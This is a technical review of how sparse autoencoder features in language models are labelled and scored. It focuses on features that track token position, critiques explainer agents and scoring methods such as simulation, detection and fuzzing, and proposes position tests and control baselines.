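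More structure made the labels more consistent. Semantic regexes were identical across samples 33.6% of the time. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the two sentence methods. In the user study, 24 AI experts wrote phrases that should or should not activate each of 12 features, and on nine of the features they did at least as well with semantic regexes as with sentences. A language model also used the labels to recognise activating excerpts for a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 16,000 features. Its accuracy averaged 0.79 with semantic regexes, 0.86 with the better sentence method and 0.78 with the other, so Boggust and colleagues are slightly generous in describing the accuracy as on par with sentences. For positional roles, the gain in consistency is probably worth more than this loss of accuracy, because the vocabulary is small and the details are numbers.

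### Explainers that run their own experiments

A more flexible approach is to let the explainer test its labels. Gurnee and colleagues needed synthetic texts to tell Haiku's newline features apart, and they suspect that better automatic labels and agentic workflows would speed up this kind of work. In three recent systems, the explainer runs experiments to test its labels.

*SAGE* (2025), by Han, Xu and colleagues, starts with a feature's ten top-activating excerpts from Neuronpedia. GPT-5 proposes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. It then writes a test text for each hypothesis, runs the text through the model being studied and its SAE, and reads the activations. Based on the result, GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries a different text. In a final review, GPT-5 can request more tests, up to three times,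 before it combines the accepted hypotheses into a description.

The starting prompt in SAGE includes activation values and key tokens but no token indices. The explainer writes its own texts, so it could in principle put a sentence after a long passage, but the review prompt limits additional test sentences to 3 to 10 words. With these short tests, SAGE could reject many wrong labels for the first-ten unit. If the hypothesis were "place names", for example, a sentence without one would activate the unit just as strongly. But few of the tests would reach far past token 10, so the unit would look almost the same as one that is always active. A unit that activates only after token 200 would stay inactive in every test, and the system would reject even a correct hypothesis.

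Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot labels, also written by GPT-5, on 120 features from three models. They had a language model write new sentences from each label and counted how many activated the feature to at least half its recorded maximum. The average rate across the 12 combinations of model and layer was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. The gap was smaller for predicting activation on existing text, where the average correlation was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. SAGE narrowed one label from negative contractions in general to "can't" alone after "won't" and "don't" failed to activate the feature. Experiments clearly help to narrow lexical labels, but this comparison provides little evidence about positional ones.

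*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes FeatureExplainer, an agent that can run Python code. For each hypothesis about a feature, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then measures the activations. It scores the hypothesis on seven metrics and uses the weakest results to revise it. It repeats this for a few rounds and reports several interpretations if distinct hypotheses do about equally well.

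With Python and access to the model, such an agent could calculate a tuning curve in seconds. However, its system prompt sets out a fixed workflow with no positional test and tells it never to modify code unless instructed. The scoring also reduces each text to a single activation, so it doesn't record which token was active. The agent is free to test late positions, but nothing in the prompt encourages it to.

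Many positional features would not get that far, because before proposing any hypothesis, the agent checks whether the feature relates to one of the topics under study, such as French or Python code, and stops if it doesn't. A companion agent, FeatureFinder, selects the features by comparing groups of prompts. It could still select a positional feature by accident if one group has longer prompts. If FeatureFinder averaged over all tokens, the first-ten unit would have a mean activation of 5 on 10-token prompts and 1.25 on 40-token prompts, so it could be mistaken for a feature that tracks the shorter prompts' topic.

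Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined hypothesis ranked above the one-shot label for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each one-shot label competed with up to four refined ones, and if all five were equally good, a refined hypothesis would come first 80% of the time by chance. In one run with Gemini on 200 features, the original label came first for 20.5% and the four revisions for between 17.5% and 24.5% each, which is close to an even split. These figures are weak evidence that the refinement loop improves the labels, though it costs only about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini.

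The third system, DAFI, is an agent described in *From Input to Output* (2026), by Liu, Li and colleagues. It writes three hypotheses for each feature: what activates the feature, what the feature promotes in the model's output and how the two are connected. The agent tests the first with texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not. It tests the second by increasing the feature's activation and measuring which next tokens become more or less likely. A language model judges the third. When a hypothesis fails, the agent revises it and repeats only the necessary tests, for up to ten rounds. It also saves successful repairs to reuse on later features.

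DAFI can collect evidence without a corpus by putting nearly every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, into a short template. The simplest template is the start-of-text marker followed by one of 255,994 tokens. This is like running every token at every position in GPT-2, but it tests only one position. The first-ten unit would activate on all 255,994 tokens, which would be strong evidence that wording is irrelevant. A unit that prefers late positions would not activate on any of them.

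The agent could vary position by changing the template and the surrounding text, and it can choose the token position for interventions on the output. In practice it stayed near the start of the text. In an experiment on 100 features, 95 triggered no further scans, and the follow-up texts for the other five averaged about four tokens. For one feature, no token activated it after the start-of-text marker alone, but 39 did after "Despite". Adding "Despite" also moved the tested token one position later, so this change alone can't separate the effect of wording from that of position. Wording is the obvious explanation here because only 39 tokens became active, but position would have been at least as plausible if almost every token had.

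Longer templates would turn this into a positional test. Placing 1,000 random tokens at each of ten positions, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 1,000, would take about 1.9 million token positions. Neuronpedia's 128-token prompts contain 4.7 million. The added text should vary so that its wording doesn't affect the result.

Liu and colleagues report input scores of 91.4% for DAFI and 78.3% for SAGE on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. The score combines how often suitable texts activate the feature with how often similar but unsuitable ones do not. This measure gives DAFI an advantage, because its agent revises hypotheses until they pass it and SAGE's does not. Across 250 features, the share for which all three hypotheses passed rose from 8% to 80% with revision. DAFI would probably do worse on positional features, because it looks for meaning in both the input and the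 output, and the tokens that features 4341 and 697 promote have no obvious meaning.

### Testing for position before labelling

These agents start with excerpts or probes of wording, and would test position only if the lexical hypotheses failed. For positional units, it makes more sense to test position first. The following routine is a proposal that no published study has tested.

1. Run the model over a corpus with full-length contexts, then over prose wrapped at several line widths. Record each unit's activation along with the token's index, its distance from the last full stop and newline, and its character count.
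2. Calculate how much of each unit's activation each quantity explains, using the tests for absolute position, boundaries and character counts.
3. If one quantity explains at least half of the variance, fill in the template from the statistics. Check the result by changing the input before publishing it.
4. If position explains a smaller but clear share, give the explainer a short summary of the statistics and excerpts that include token indices. Add the excerpts where the tuning curve's predictions are worst, and ask for both the positional and the lexical condition.
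5. Send the remaining units to ordinary word-based labelling.

The main reason for this order is that an explainer given only excerpts nearly always finds a verbal pattern. The statistics also make the explainer's task easier. For the first-ten unit, the summary could be as short as "mean activation 5.0 at tokens 1 to 10 and 0.0 at tokens 11 to 1,024, in all three sources", which a current language model should easily turn into a label. The summary should stay brief because extra context can make explanations vaguer, according to earlier evidence cited in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026).

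The routine should add little computation, because a labelling pipeline already records activations and the statistics need no language model. It would also change few labels. At the rate EleutherAI found in GPT-2, a layer with 24,576 features would have fewer than 25 that track absolute position. Features that track position within a sentence or line would add to that number, but a person could probably still check each one.

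The cut-off of one half is a weak point because a unit that responds to headlines could pass it if too many contexts start at the top of a document. The third step therefore includes a check with changed inputs. The routine also has no good test for planned length, so a unit that tracks planned length would go to word-based labelling.

Liu and Deng provide some support for sorting features before labelling them, although they did not test for position. Without running any text, they compare a feature's weights with the model's vocabulary and check whether its ten most strongly associated tokens form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "ice". On average, about 24% of features per layer passed this test in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. A language model judging the same groups mostly agreed with the test (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Liu and Deng conclude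 that semantic descriptions alone don't explain what every feature does.

This filter could identify some features that are safe to send straight to word-based labelling. Failing it does not indicate a positional role, since about three-quarters of features fail. That share depends on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the medians of one layer in each model.

### Single features or the geometry

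Chughtai and Lau object that a list of accurate labels loses the geometry, so even a perfect label for each feature might be the wrong goal. Gurnee and colleagues make a related point about Haiku, calling the burden of describing a model in many small pieces a "complexity tax". If the character count and the line width had ten features each, describing how the model compares them could take up to 100 pairwise interactions. Geometrically, an attention head rotates one curve until it lines up with the other at a small offset. After finding one such head, the researchers correctly predicted from the geometry that there had to be others, because a single head could not produce a sufficiently curved output.

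But the same project is evidence for starting with features. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They later learned from the features that they had to distinguish line width from character count, and that the model represents the width only on newline tokens. They say the geometric analysis takes a lot of researchers' time. It is straightforward when the variable is known and continuous, but difficult for concepts that are hard to express as a number. They consider it an existence proof rather than a general method.

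Position is close to the best case for geometric analysis, because a program can calculate a token's index, its distance from a full stop or its character count directly from the text. The objection about unknown variables is therefore weaker here than for most features, but it still applies when a model counts from an unexpected place, as Haiku's attention heads sometimes do with "@@".

Single features still need their own labels, because search pages and circuit graphs list features one at a time. A sensible compromise is to give each feature a short label with its peak and width, and link it to a shared description of the family and its curve. The shared description may also stay useful for longer, since another SAE for the same layer may have no exact counterpart of a feature such as 4341.

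## Scoring a positional description

A label implies a prediction for every token, so a program can score it by comparing those predictions with the recorded activations. The first-ten unit, for example, is active on only the first 10 tokens of a 128-token context that opens a document. If every sentence is 20 tokens long, the label "first ten tokens of a sentence" predicts activity at tokens 1 to 10, 21 to 30 and so on, for a total of 68 tokens, because the context ends eight tokens into the seventh sentence. Those 68 include all 10 active tokens, so recall is 100%, but only 10 of the 68 predictions are right, so precision is 15%. Together, recall and precision measure how well a label meets the standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which is that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs its label describes.

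Both numbers depend on where the contexts begin. The table compares contexts that start at the beginning of a document with contexts that start at random points in 1,000-token documents joined end to end.

| Label for the first-ten unit | Precision / recall, contexts open a document | Precision / recall, random starting points |
|---|---|---|
| First ten tokens of the context | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
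| First ten tokens of a sentence | 15% / 100% | 8% / 50% |
| Start of document (its first ten tokens) | 100% / 100% | 8% / 1% |

The label "start of document" is wrong for this unit, but it scores perfectly if every test context begins at the start of a document. If the contexts start at random points instead, the label's precision falls to chance, which is 8% because the unit is active on 8% of all tokens.

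Labelling pipelines rarely score every token like this. They usually give the label and a small set of excerpts to another language model, the judge, which predicts where the unit is active. The score therefore depends on what the judge can infer about position.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the judge receives the label and a list of tokens with their activations hidden, and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each one. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}$ and the recorded activations $a$ over all tokens in all excerpts:

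$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar{a})(\hat{a}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar{a})^2\,\sum(\hat{a}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

On full contexts that start at the beginning of a document, the label "first ten tokens of a sentence" scores 0.27, while the correct label scores 1. Doubling every prediction leaves $r$ unchanged, so simulation scores don't test whether the activation size in a label such as "activation about 5" is right.

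The judge receives the tokens in order but without their indices. Like the explainer, it can therefore count correctly only if the list starts at the first token of the context. In the version of Bills and colleagues' method that uses less compute, the judge also has to count without writing anything, because a program reads the predictions directly from its probabilities.

The choice of excerpts can also inflate scores. Simulation sets usually mix top-activating excerpts with random ones. Suppose a set has five 32-token excerpts from the start of a context and five from later. A judge that predicts the same activation for every token of the first five, and zero for the rest, can get a correlation of 0.43 without identifying which tokens in an excerpt are active. The label "openings of articles" could earn that score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a similar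 effect in OpenAI's published data, using 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. The files list the top-activating sequences first, so a rule that ignores the label and predicts activity on the first five sequences scores 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so the comparison somewhat overstates its performance. Subtracting each excerpt's mean from both the predictions and the activations removes any credit for predicting only which excerpts are active.

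Detection is an easier task, in which the judge only decides which excerpts activate the unit at all. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran models on 256-token contexts and showed the judge 32-token excerpts, five at a time, with no marks or indices. If sentences are 20 tokens long, every excerpt contains one of the first ten tokens of some sentence, so a judge that applied the sentence label literally would answer yes every time and score 50%, which is chance. A bad label should score that low, but the correct label may do no better, because the judge can't tell which excerpts include the first ten tokens of a context unless it sees the start-of-text marker or the excerpt happens to read like an opening.

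Detection also needs excerpts on which the unit is inactive. Paulo and colleagues draw these at random, which works for most features because they activate on less than 0.1% of tokens. A very dense feature such as 697 would have almost no inactive excerpts to draw.

In fuzzing, the judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the label. EleutherAI's first version made its wrong examples by marking random inactive tokens in excerpts that activate the feature. For the first-ten unit, a correct example has tokens 1 to 10 marked, and a wrong one has ten tokens marked at random between 11 and 32. The label "first ten tokens of a sentence" fits the correct example, and it fits the wrong one only if all ten marks land on tokens 21 to 30, which happens about once in 650,000 draws. A judge that applied this label exactly would therefore give it a nearly perfect score,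 even though its precision is only 15%.

Actual judges are less exact, and they can infer the answer from where the marks are. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 small features. In 91% of the activating excerpts, the strongest activation is on the middle token. Answering yes whenever the middle token is marked gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correctly and wrongly marked examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models used as judges. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. If the wrong marks were instead spread uniformly at random, the same rule would get 0.880. There is little sign that the judges relied on the middle token, although only 16 examples per judge could have revealed it.

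A cropped excerpt gives the wrong information for scoring a positional label. The label describes a token's position in the full context, but the excerpt shows only its position in the crop, which is an artefact.

Fuzzing is also the least reliable of these scores in tests by van der Ben and colleagues. When they reworded labels without changing the meaning, stable differences between features accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in fuzzing scores, compared with more than 80% for simulation and detection. Simulation, however, is sensitive to which excerpts are sampled, and a new sample reshuffles its top-scoring features.

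### Tests that generate new text

A generation test, such as the one Han and colleagues used to evaluate SAGE, scores a label by writing texts from it alone and measuring the share that activate the unit. This works well for many lexical labels. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gemma 2 9B feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as coding syntax and web development. Text written from that label did not activate the feature, but text written from the paper's own label, about the Dart programming language, activated it strongly.

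The test requires ten sentences of 15 to 30 words and uses the same pass mark as the SAGE evaluation, half of the feature's recorded maximum. Thirty words are roughly 40 tokens, so no sentence can reach position 500. The description "Active from token 500 onwards" would therefore score 0 out of 10 even if it were exactly right.

The first-ten unit has the opposite problem. Every text has a beginning, so sentences on any topic activate it, and every label scores 10 out of 10. He and colleagues also use an input score, for which a model writes five texts that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passes if the average of the highest activations is greater for the first five. For the first-ten unit, both averages are about 5 and small effects of wording decide the result, so any label, including the correct one, passes about half the time.

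SAEExplainer also uses generated text for training. The explainer writes six candidate labels for a feature, and another model writes four short texts from each label. A label's score is the feature's highest activation on its four texts, and the explainer learns to prefer high-scoring labels. SAEExplainer discards a feature if no label reaches a minimum activation, or if the best and worst labels differ by less than 10%. The first rule would exclude a late-position unit, and the second would probably exclude the first-ten unit. The explainer would then get no feedback on either kind of unit.

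The feature-sensitivity test also relies on short generated texts, but it has a different fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably a feature activates on texts that resemble its known examples. They ran models on 128-token sequences and cropped each example to ten tokens on either side of an active token. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar texts from 15 of these crops, without seeing any label. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature.

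The test uses no label, so it can't reject a correct one. It also excludes most late-position units before scoring them. Tian and colleagues keep a feature only if at least 90% of its own crops still activate it. A unit that needs position 100 fails this check because positions restart at 1 in each crop, and a unit that needs position 500 never activates in the 128-token sequences. The crop check removed 51% of the features tested in Gemma 2 2B SAEs with about 65,000 features, and 79% in those with about a million. Nobody has measured how many of the removed features were positional, and features that depend on distant words would fail too. The average sensitivities therefore describe features that activate in short texts.

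Some effect of position remains after this filter. In around 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens come before the words meant to activate the feature, and these texts fail more often. Tian and colleagues consider this a slight limitation, since most of these texts still succeed, but it could matter more for individual features. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero even though their labels scored above 0.9, and three of them may have done so because the generated text began with the target words. The first-ten unit would get a perfect sensitivity whatever common property GPT-4.1-mini identified in the crops.

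### Scoring with position included

The simplest repair is to show the judge each token's index in the context, or its distance from a boundary if the label counts from a boundary. Detection then becomes easy for the first-ten unit, because an excerpt covering tokens 201 to 232 can't activate it. For a purely positional label, an executable rule can replace the judge. For a mixed label such as "Lisbon, early in the context", a judge can check the word and code can check the position.

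Generation tests need a similar change. The model should write only the wording, and a program should place it at several positions after varied filler. The score should use only the activations on the target tokens. If it used the highest activation anywhere in the text, activation on the first ten tokens of the filler would count as a success.

Random negative examples rarely contain the same words as the positive ones, so they can't show whether a unit responds to a word in general or only in some places. A better set matches on wording and position separately, following the crossed design for changing inputs. To match on wording, the labeller takes a passage from the start of a context and repeats it 200 tokens later. The label "first ten tokens of a sentence" then makes the same prediction for both copies and scores 50%. To match on position, the labeller looks for inactive tokens at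 the indices where the unit is usually active. These tokens would show that a positional label is wrong for a unit that responds to words. The first-ten unit has no such tokens, which supports its label.

Positive and negative fuzzing examples should also have their marks in the same places within the excerpt. For instance, the first ten tokens could be marked in both a positive excerpt from tokens 1 to 32 and a negative one from tokens 201 to 232. Chen proves that a rule that uses only the marks scores exactly 50% if the marks follow the same distribution in positive and negative examples. Chen has not built such a set, but a program could easily build one for positional units.

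Test data should include domains and context lengths that the explainer never saw. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even a high-scoring label might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a lexical label may score lower on computer code because the feature belongs to another domain. But a label that ends "whatever the words" should also hold for code, so a lower score there counts against it.

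Longer contexts also make some errors more visible. In 1,024-token contexts, the precision of the description "first ten tokens of a sentence" falls from 15% to 2%. Longer contexts can activate units that looked dead, too. In a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never activated in 10 million tokens of 256-token contexts, compared with 5% in 1,024-token contexts. Position probably explains little of this difference, since only 1% never activated on text closer to the SAE's training data, even in the short contexts.

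Finally, the labeller should report precision and recall over all tokens. Many pipelines use balanced samples or balanced accuracy, which hide how often an over-broad label is wrong. For example, the label "first ten tokens of a sentence" is right on all active tokens and 51% of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is 75%, but 85% of the activations it predicts do not occur. Precision also requires a cut-off between active and inactive tokens, and a unit whose activation rises and falls gradually has no natural one. A better score for such a unit is the share of variance explained by the predicted activations, which also penalises predictions of the wrong magnitude, unlike correlation.

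*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) suggests testing the scores themselves, with one test for missing labels and another for extra ones. For the first-ten unit, a labeller could narrow the description to "first five tokens of the context" and then widen it to "first twenty". A good score should fall in both cases. Precision stays at 100% for the narrower description and recall stays at 100% for the wider one, so neither is enough alone. EleutherAI's original form of fuzzing would also fail to detect the error in the wider description, because ten random marks between tokens 11 and 32 almost never all fall within the first twenty.

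### One label for several units

A label can predict a unit's activations well and still fail to identify the unit. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls it a collision when several features share a label. In a public set of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. McCann expects automatic labels to collide more often, but has not measured this.

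The information in a set of labels measures how far they identify features:

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Here $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number that share label $a$. Identifying one of the 722 features takes about 9.5 bits, of which the labels provide 6.65. Suppose four features are active on tokens 1–10, 11–20, 21–30 and 31–40 respectively, and an explainer labels all four "beginning of text". The labels then provide none of the 2 bits needed to identify one of them.

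Detection can't reveal this collision because an excerpt covering tokens 1 to 40 activates all four features and later excerpts activate none, so all four labels get the same high score. McCann's less compute-intensive correction divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label, which would turn 0.9 into 0.225. It only counts labels with identical wording, so rewording one label as "start of the text" would avoid part of the penalty.

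The more thorough correction is a discrimination score, which compares each feature with several neighbours, meaning other features that are active on similar texts. The judge sees one text that activates only the first feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the one that better fits the first feature's label. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as detection.

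The four positional features need a modified test, because any text longer than 40 tokens activates all of them. The judge must compare tokens, with their indices shown, and the neighbours should be features with the same label or adjacent ranges. A judge would probably consider an earlier token a better fit for "beginning of text", so the first feature would score 1, the next two 0.67 and 0.33, and the last 0. The average is only 0.5, but the first feature's score alone would make the label look excellent, so the labeller should look at the whole group. Labels that state each range would score 1 for all four.

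He et al. measure collisions differently, and their measure could penalise correct positional labels. They take the 10% of feature pairs whose decoder vectors are least similar and count how many have labels among the most similar 10%. By this measure, Neuronpedia's default labels for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B collide in 15.9% of such pairs and SAEExplainer's in 3.7%. But a dense feature and its opposite have the least similar vectors possible, and accurate labels for them might be "high early in a sentence" and "high late in a sentence". A program that compares sentences by meaning could easily rate these labels as near-duplicates.

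### Control baselines

A score means little unless it is compared with what a wrong label or an irrelevant rule would get on the same data. The usual control is to give the judge another unit's label. On text windows that Chen cut at random offsets, a commercial model called Jev averaged a simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels of 49 features and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For a positional unit, the control label should come from another positional unit, because an unrelated label such as "words about tax law" would be too easy to beat.

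A second control shuffles the position indices given to the judge or the rule, while keeping the words and activations in order. The label "First ten tokens of the context" then predicts ten random tokens, so its precision should fall from 100% to about 8% in 128-token contexts. If a judge's score hardly changes, the judge was relying on the wording. A lexical label's score should stay the same, because it doesn't depend on the indices.

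Chen recommends counting a score as evidence for a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label, such as one that always predicts activity at the same index. This standard needs adjusting for positional labels. If a unit is active only on the first token, the best such rule is "predict activity at token 1", which is also the correct label, so the label can only tie. A fairer baseline is the single rule that works best across all the units, which scored only 0.015 on Chen's random windows.

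The last control is to repeat the tests on a copy of the model with randomised weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in many settings, SAE features from randomised Pythia models had label scores similar to those from trained models. Positional features may be especially likely to survive randomisation, because an untrained transformer still has a causal mask, and one built like GPT-2 also adds a different random vector at each position. A labeller could train an SAE on the randomised copy and count how many features pass the same positional tests. If about as many pass as in the original, a perfect score still means that the label describes the unit, but it is not evidence that the model learned to track position.
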